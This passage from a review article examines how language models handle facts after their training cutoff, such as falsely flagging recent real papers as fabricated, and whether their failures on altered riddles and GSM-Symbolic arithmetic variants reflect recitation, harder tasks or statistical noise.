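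These gains are small and may be slightly overstated, because Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates for each model and reported the best one. When they retrained two of the models, the scores on later questions changed by 0.015 and 0.012. The gains also varied greatly between models. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09 on questions after its cutoff, while Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse. Models that had already been trained on more text per parameter generally gained less, though the 8B Llama did not fit the pattern. If that holds for larger models, the most heavily trained ones may be the hardest to update this way.

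### Treating the unfamiliar as false

Conferences have begun to check submitted papers for invented references, sometimes with language models, which may call a real paper fake if they don't know it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on a mix of real and fabricated references and recorded how often they called a real paper fake. The table compares real papers from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 and 2025.

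| Model | Approximate cutoff | Real papers called fake, 2021–2023 | Real papers called fake, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
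| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.4, which has a later training cutoff than GPT-5.1, had a false accusation rate of 28% on papers from 2024, compared with 56% for GPT-5.1. Kim and colleagues stress that 28% is still far from zero, although those papers predate GPT-5.4's cutoff. But GPT-5.4's rate on the older papers was already 23%, so most of that error is unrelated to time, and the later cutoff seems to have closed nearly all the gap for 2024. On papers from 2025, GPT-5.4 was wrong 57% of the time and GPT-5.1 99%. The models may also differ in ways other than their training data.

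However, a later cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise more recent papers. Qwen3-235B has a later cutoff than Gemini 2.5 Pro but flagged more than three times as many of them. A model may learn too little about a paper in its training data to recognise it later.

To test whether the Claude models knew the recent papers or were just slower to accuse, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors.

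| Model | Papers whose authors it could name | Real papers it called fake | Papers it accepted without being able to name the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 84% |

Claude Opus 4.7 accepted most of the papers whose authors it couldn't name, but it didn't accept everything, since it caught 72% of the fabricated recent references in the main experiment. A model might recognise a paper without being able to name its authors from the title, so 84% probably overstates how often Opus accepted a paper it had never seen. Even so, some of the difference between the models seems to come from how they treat gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5.1 drew a false conclusion from not knowing. That error is closer to the 2021 concern about unfamiliar conditions than a missing fact is, and more facts would only hide it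 until the next unfamiliar paper.

Reminding a model that it has a cutoff does not reliably fix this. Kim and colleagues added a note to the prompt telling the model to answer "uncertain" if a paper might postdate its training data. GPT-5.1 stopped accusing recent papers, but it answered "uncertain" on 94% of the recent references and on 53% of the older ones, which it had judged without the note. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" to almost everything. Of the four models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a useful distinction, answering "uncertain" on 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones. A conference that used it would still have to check about half of the recent references by hand.

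### Search and supplied documents

A search tool can supply information missing from a model's training data, but only if the model uses it. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions, stated the library version in every prompt and let the model reason before answering, but it never searched. They attribute this to the model having no information that a function had changed, and so no reason to look it up. The instruction to output only the missing code may also have discouraged searching. A coding assistant instructed to consult the documentation might behave quite differently.

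Reasoning without search did little to narrow the gap. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1's gap between stable and evolving functions grew from 7.5 points at the oldest release to 24.8 at the newest. With reasoning, the gap was slightly smaller throughout but grew almost as much, from 5.2 to 21.7 points.

Putting a short description of the missing function in the prompt, with the function's name removed, worked better, raising accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number made almost no difference. The description conveyed what the programmer was trying to do, which would help with old functions as well as new ones. The model also still had to recall the name, so this isn't quite evidence that documentation closes the gap after the cutoff.

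When models do look things up, they can misread what they find. Kim and colleagues let models query databases of published papers, with up to five lookups per reference. With lookups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the fabricated references, up from 78%, but the share of real papers it called fake rose from 13% to 43%. The models tended to call a reference fake as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database is incomplete and some take weeks or months to add new papers. At these rates, if a conference checked 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated, the model would catch nearly all 20 but also label about 420 genuine ones as fake.

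Kim and colleagues solved this by changing how the model used the lookups. They first ran their own checking software, then passed only the references it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They developed the software alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit. Both lookup experiments used mostly papers from 2021 to 2023, so the figures show how lookups go wrong in general. Incomplete records of new papers would probably make the problem worse.

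Search can also return an answer that is correct for the wrong date. This is a problem in law, because courts often have to apply the rule that was in force when something happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* contains 312 questions on German statutes, which a language model drafted and experts checked. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. The email is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter that January, but a model with older training data would wrongly classify it as invalid. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful until the law changed that August, so a model that relies on today's statute gets the answer wrong.

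The researchers compared models working from memory, models with web search, and models with two kinds of retrieval, in which software supplies passages from a fixed collection. The retrieval systems identified the date of the facts, then supplied only the provisions in force on that date. Models working from memory did very badly on amendments made after their cutoff. Web search did not reliably improve answers, and on the historical questions it biased models towards the newest version of the law. Both kinds of retrieval improved the answers to every type of question.

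Models may favour new law partly because of how they choose among sources. The paper cites work by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages and found that models ranked the "newer" ones higher even though the text hadn't changed. Date filtering prevents this, but it needs a collection in which every document carries the dates on which it applied, and few subjects outside law have one. Search remains more practical for ordinary questions about current events, and its value depends on whether the model searches when it should and how it interprets the results.

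### When a new wording looks like the passage of time

Most of these studies tried only one prompt, which could distort their results. Kim and colleagues tested four models on 150 of their references with four versions of the prompt. Changing the wording alone moved the share of real papers that a model called fake by 10 to 37 percentage points. For comparison, GPT-5.1's share was 35 points higher for recent papers than for older ones. The models' ranking barely changed between prompts, so comparisons between models are safer than any single figure.

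The 150 references came from the main set, where nearly all the real papers date from 2021 to 2023, so the experiment doesn't show how much wording matters after the cutoff. Kim and colleagues still apply the same caution to their figures for recent papers. If a new wording raised the error rate equally for old and new papers, the difference between them would stay the same. This can't be assumed, because the cutoff reminder changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on recent references much more than on older ones. A researcher who wrote a more cautious prompt might therefore find a much smaller effect of time with the same model.

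Changes that providers make to a model without renaming it can also distort the comparison. Between May and September 2026, the share of older real papers that Claude Opus 4.7 called fake rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, with the same prompt and settings. That 8.2-point rise is far larger than the 0.1-point difference between older and recent papers in the May run. If Kim and colleagues had compared the September results for older papers with the May results for recent ones, Opus would have appeared to improve after its cutoff.

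### What a clean test needs

A cleaner experiment could reuse the design of *Mind the Gap*, which compared two copies of one model with different cutoffs. The newer copy's training text should run well past the last question in the test, since models know the last months before their cutoff poorly. Both copies would answer the same dated questions, once from memory and once with search. Here is an example with invented figures:

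| | Accuracy on questions before the older copy's cutoff | Accuracy on questions after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer copy, from memory | 82% | 72% | 10 points |
| Older copy, from memory | 80% | 48% | 32 points |
| Older copy, with search | 84% | 70% | 14 points |

The newer copy's training data covers both periods, so its 10-point drop suggests that the later questions are harder. Subtracting it from the older copy's drop leaves 22 points due to the cutoff. With search, the older copy's drop is only 4 points larger than the newer copy's, so search closes 18 of the 22 points. The comparison would be simpler with questions on which the newer copy does equally well in both periods.

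The researchers should repeat all of this with several prompts and report the range, as Sclar and colleagues recommend. If the 22-point gap shrank to 8 points under another reasonable wording, its size would depend on the prompt as much as on the date. They should also count refusals separately from wrong answers and record whether the model searched.

Some questions should come with an article that contains the answer, to distinguish missing facts from a weaker ability to generalise. A model that fails from memory but succeeds with the article lacks only the facts. A model that still does worse on recent articles than on equally difficult older ones has a broader problem, which search won't solve.

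The test would need many questions. With 500 in each period, chance alone could shift the 22-point estimate by about 4 points in either direction, more than many of the gains Öncel and colleagues measured from newer data.

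## Whether failures on altered tasks show recitation

In a well-known riddle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, one eats the other. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. Suppose the boat can instead hold all four, and a language model still answers seven. The model seems to have recited a solution that appeared many times in its training data instead of solving the altered version.

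A lower score on task variants doesn't prove recitation, because the variants may be harder than the originals or the difference may be due to luck in which questions the researchers drew. Each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model recites a stored solution | Wrong answers that match the original problem's answer, and failures on variants that are easier than the original |
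| The variant is harder | Losses that grow with something measurable, such as the size of the numbers, and that shrink when a calculator does the sums |
| The difference is noise | A drop that shrinks or changes direction when researchers repeat the test with more questions |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. It might recite on famous riddles and merely slip on longer sums.

### Arithmetic in base 9

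Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each. One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9, 27 plus 35 is 63, because 7 plus 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. A model that recited ordinary addition would answer 62.

In other tasks, the models had to write programs in an imaginary version of Python that counts list positions from 1, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and find chords on a retuned guitar. These are concept shifts because an input such as "27 + 35" stays the same and only the right answer changes.

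To check that a model's failures did not come from misunderstanding the new rule, Wu and colleagues also asked it a much simpler question, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). They chose bases close to ten to keep the sums about equally hard, and mixed common bases (8 and 16, which programmers use) with rare ones (9 and 11). A model that does better in the common bases is probably benefiting from having more examples of them in its training data.

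Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all from 2023 or earlier. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only in the usual conditions.

The drop in accuracy when models add in base 9 instead of base 10 seems to show that their skill depended on practice with the usual rules, which is a weaker claim than recitation. A person who has always added in base 10 would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, even without having memorised any sums. To show that a model was repeating ordinary addition, one would want to know how many of its wrong answers were the base-10 sum.

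### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to school arithmetic. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it and made it vary more between sets of 100 questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the models' training data.

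GSM-Symbolic also tests problems with added clauses. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A further clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the total to $18. Models' scores fell with each added clause, by more each time. But each clause also adds work, so greater difficulty explains the result at least as well as recitation does.

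The most famous result came from adding clauses that should not have changed the answers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues called "No-Op". In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally restore their scores.

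Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

### How far luck can move a score

Suppose a model gets 95% of 100 original questions right and 90% of 100 variants, a drop of 5 points. A score of p on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the two sets of questions are independent, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

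√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100) ≈ 0.037.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 12-point drop to a 2-point gain.

Every GSM-Symbolic variant comes from one of the original questions, so the two sets aren't independent, and it is better to count the questions whose result changed. If five went from right to wrong and none went the other way, luck alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. If ten went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, it would do so about 30% of the time. So even with paired questions, a net loss of five in 100 is never significant at the usual 5% level.

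Writing more variants helps only up to a point. With 5,000 variants, the score on them is quite precise, but a score of 95% on only 100 original questions still has a margin of error of about 4 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* adds that the standard formula for this margin usually gives margins that are too narrow for small tests.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, contains the best-known statistical criticism of GSM-Symbolic. It reports a separate test for each of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral-7B), one did significantly better (Llama 3 8B), and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Only total scores were available, so the tests couldn't pair each variant with its original and probably missed some real drops.

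Seven models from different families, compared as a group, showed weak evidence of a real drop. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.047 for the largest model of each family and 0.078 for the smallest.

They also explained the growing variation on longer problems. The number of right answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 3 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and about 5 for one that is right 60% of the time. So scores will spread out more as questions get harder, whether or not a model is matching patterns.

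The criticism did not reach the irrelevant clauses. All 25 models did significantly worse on those questions.

### Larger numbers

One GSM-Symbolic template is based on a problem about 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and the rest bouncy balls. The template draws a total between 100 and 500, so it can never produce the original problem, and its sums are longer.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often two small models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, then estimated the effect on this template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original's. This estimated loss of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across all the variants. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated loss was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers only one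 template, so it shows that larger numbers can lower a weak model's score by several points but not how much of the total drop they explain.

In the revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues cite this critique and defend their choice of numbers. They write that they deliberately kept the ranges close to those in GSM8K and that models still do arithmetic accurately within them. They did not change their main conclusion.

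Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested that defence by comparing all the whole numbers in the variants with those in the 100 originals. The variants' numbers were larger, by a moderate but statistically clear amount. They then gave every question a score for the size of its numbers,

γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written in the question. The original toy problem scores about 5.1. A variant with 300 toys, 50 blocks, 40 animals and 60 rings scores about 7.6.

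Next they reran 20 of the open language models and fitted a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. It estimates the effect of a question being a variant rather than an original, with or without allowing for γ. Eight of the 20 language models showed a significant change between originals and variants. By chance alone, about one in 20 would, so noise can't explain the whole effect. In four of the eight, the change was no longer significant once the statistical model included γ.

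Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt. When Phi-2 had to write a short Python program and let the computer do the arithmetic, its accuracy no longer dropped, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic errors. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B lost accuracy only with the standard GSM8K examples, and larger numbers didn't explain their losses. The researchers found no explanation for these losses except patterns learned from training data.

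Three other models also showed no significant change under any of the four alternative prompts. That might be recitation triggered by familiar wording or ordinary prompt sensitivity, and the experiment can't tell which. The significance tests also used only 100 templates, so a model without a significant drop may still have a small one. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

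The number of models that seem to recite on GSM-Symbolic is therefore much smaller than the original paper implied, though probably not zero.

### Whether the kiwi clause is irrelevant

The finding about irrelevant clauses held up against the statistical criticism, but a clause that a researcher considers irrelevant might look relevant to a careful reader. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new test of this with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their No-Op questions, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On the full set of 945, they found almost the same drop in accuracy as in 2024.

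They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117 of the 945. One approved clause offers a discount on orders of 50 or more items, but the customer in the question buys fewer. A rejected one mentions that officials later counted three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which could change his total. On the 117 questions with approved clauses, the three models' scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

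This is good evidence that many of the distracting clauses in the new set were ambiguous, but not that newer models have learned to ignore distractions. GPT-4o, which lost 32 points in the original test, also did well on the approved questions, so the improvement came from the choice of questions.

The filter also has a weakness. If language models tend to misread the same clauses, a model acting as judge will reject the ones that the tested models would have misread. A second judge, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, so the two often disagreed, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. With only 117 questions, a real drop of several points could go unnoticed.

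The question about Oliver's kiwis is a harder case for the post's argument. The researchers suggest that a model may reasonably assume a detail matters because the questioner mentioned it. But the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones still count. Giving the questions to people would show how many of the clauses mislead in this way.

### Riddles with a stock answer

A drop in accuracy fits all three explanations, but a particular wrong answer may fit only one. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants they wrote by hand, which keep the story but change the answer. Many variants are trivial. They report near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles but don't give the scores. On the variants, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 59.7% right.

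One variant describes a condemned man who must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the classic version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is safe. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions, on the grounds that lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous after three days without food.

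A difficult puzzle might make a model choose the wrong room, but difficulty doesn't explain this reason for choosing it. A lion that has gone three days without food is still dangerous, and no unclear wording in the question suggests otherwise. The reasoning is correct only for a different puzzle. Random error is also an unlikely explanation, since it would not lead three companies' models to the same false claim.

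Suppose a model gets 60 variants wrong, and an ordinary mistake would match the original puzzle's answer one time in ten. Ordinary mistakes alone would then produce about six matches. If there were 40, recitation would be by far the best explanation, even if the variants were hard and the test was small. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this kind of error "phantom recall" and describe it as common, but they don't count how many wrong answers match the original's. Their examples show that models recite, but not how much of the 40% failure rate comes from reciting.

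Some of the failures are also debatable. In another variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is that they never collide, but the models gave the answer to the classic puzzle, where each ant can choose either direction and the chance of a collision is 75%. One model's answer included a note that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The original phrase makes little sense, so this could be a sensible correction. Plenty of people would miss the official answer to the lion puzzle, which is the room of fires, because it is "full of fireplace" and the fires are presumably contained.

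The researchers wrote the variants with known failures in mind, so a 40% failure rate is weak evidence of how often a model would recite in ordinary use. A puzzle that thousands of web pages repeat with the same answer is also an extreme case, since most questions people ask have no stock answer to recall.

### Questions with no right answer

The most recent of these studies tested whether models detect that a familiar kind of problem no longer makes sense. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic. A language model rewrote each problem in seven ways, at five levels of severity, and automatic checks removed versions that broke the rules for their type, leaving 4,473 of 5,673. The study appeared in August 2026, but the four models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

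Six of the seven kinds of change keep the original answer. The table shows scores for four of them, with each answer weighted by how much of the text had changed.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
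| Extra background text | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Rewording, irrelevant sentences, padding, typos and changes of layout barely affected the two stronger models. GPT-4o mini lost about 20 points when the problems contained irrelevant sentences, even though a judge had checked that the sentences were irrelevant, so ambiguous clauses don't fully explain the failures of weaker models. The irrelevant sentences did not hurt the score of Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four models overall.

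In the seventh kind of change, the question becomes unanswerable, and the right response is to point that out.

| Why the question has no answer | Share that models refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It refers to something invented | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

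A question with an impossible premise might ask how many apples a girl has left after giving away 12 of her 8. On such questions, the three stronger models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number. Correct arithmetic on a nonsensical question resembles the "competent errors" that Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2021. It is also a kind of recitation, in which the model repeats a familiar routine rather than a stored answer.

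The prompt is another possible cause, because it told the models to return a final number, which discourages objections. That can't be the full explanation, because the same models objected to missing information more than nine times in ten. But a missing number stops the calculation, while a model can calculate an answer from an impossible premise without noticing the problem unless it checks whether the story makes sense. GPT-4o mini marked all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and Golsefid didn't check its marks against human ones, so the low figures for impossible premises could also be partly due to marking errors.

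### Size, reasoning training and published variants

Being larger doesn't reliably keep a model from reciting. On the riddle variants, GPT-4o got 29.5% right, while Qwen 2.5 7B, presumably a far smaller model, got 49.7%. People graded GPT-4o's answers and software graded Qwen's, but the software's grades matched human grades about 96% of the time, so the gap is probably real. Phi-4-mini was likewise far better than three more accurate models at noticing impossible premises.

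The evidence for reasoning training is stronger. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared three pairs of models on the 149 variants, treating one model in each pair as the "thinking" model.

| "Thinking" model | Other model | Only the first was right | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3: 59.7% | GPT-4o: 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

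The result for OpenAI's models is far too lopsided to be luck. The Gemini result is borderline, and a gap like the one between the Claude models would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, is a later model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, the comparison suggests that working through a problem step by step makes a model more likely to notice that a familiar riddle has changed. But the best reasoning model still got 40% of the variants wrong, and in Golsefid's study, the reasoning model o4-mini did no better on impossible premises than GPT-4o mini, which does not reason.

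The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, telling five open models not to use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions, among other rules. This raised their scores on the riddle variants by a small amount, 5 to 10 points. The models could evidently solve some of the variants they had been getting wrong.

The newest models' performance on these tests is much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the newest model in any of them, and Anthropic has since replaced it several times. Its results in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* are reassuring about school arithmetic, but they can't show that the gap has narrowed since 2024, because GPT-4o's gap disappeared on the same approved questions.

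High scores on the published variants would now be weak evidence that a model isn't reciting. The GSM-Symbolic questions have been public since 2024, so a model may have trained on them, making them as familiar as the originals. ARC-AGI scores started near zero on each new version and then rose quickly, which suggests that progress on a known test need not carry over to the next one. New variants of old riddles, written after a model's training cutoff, would be a better test of recitation, especially if researchers counted how many wrong answers would have been correct for the original riddle.
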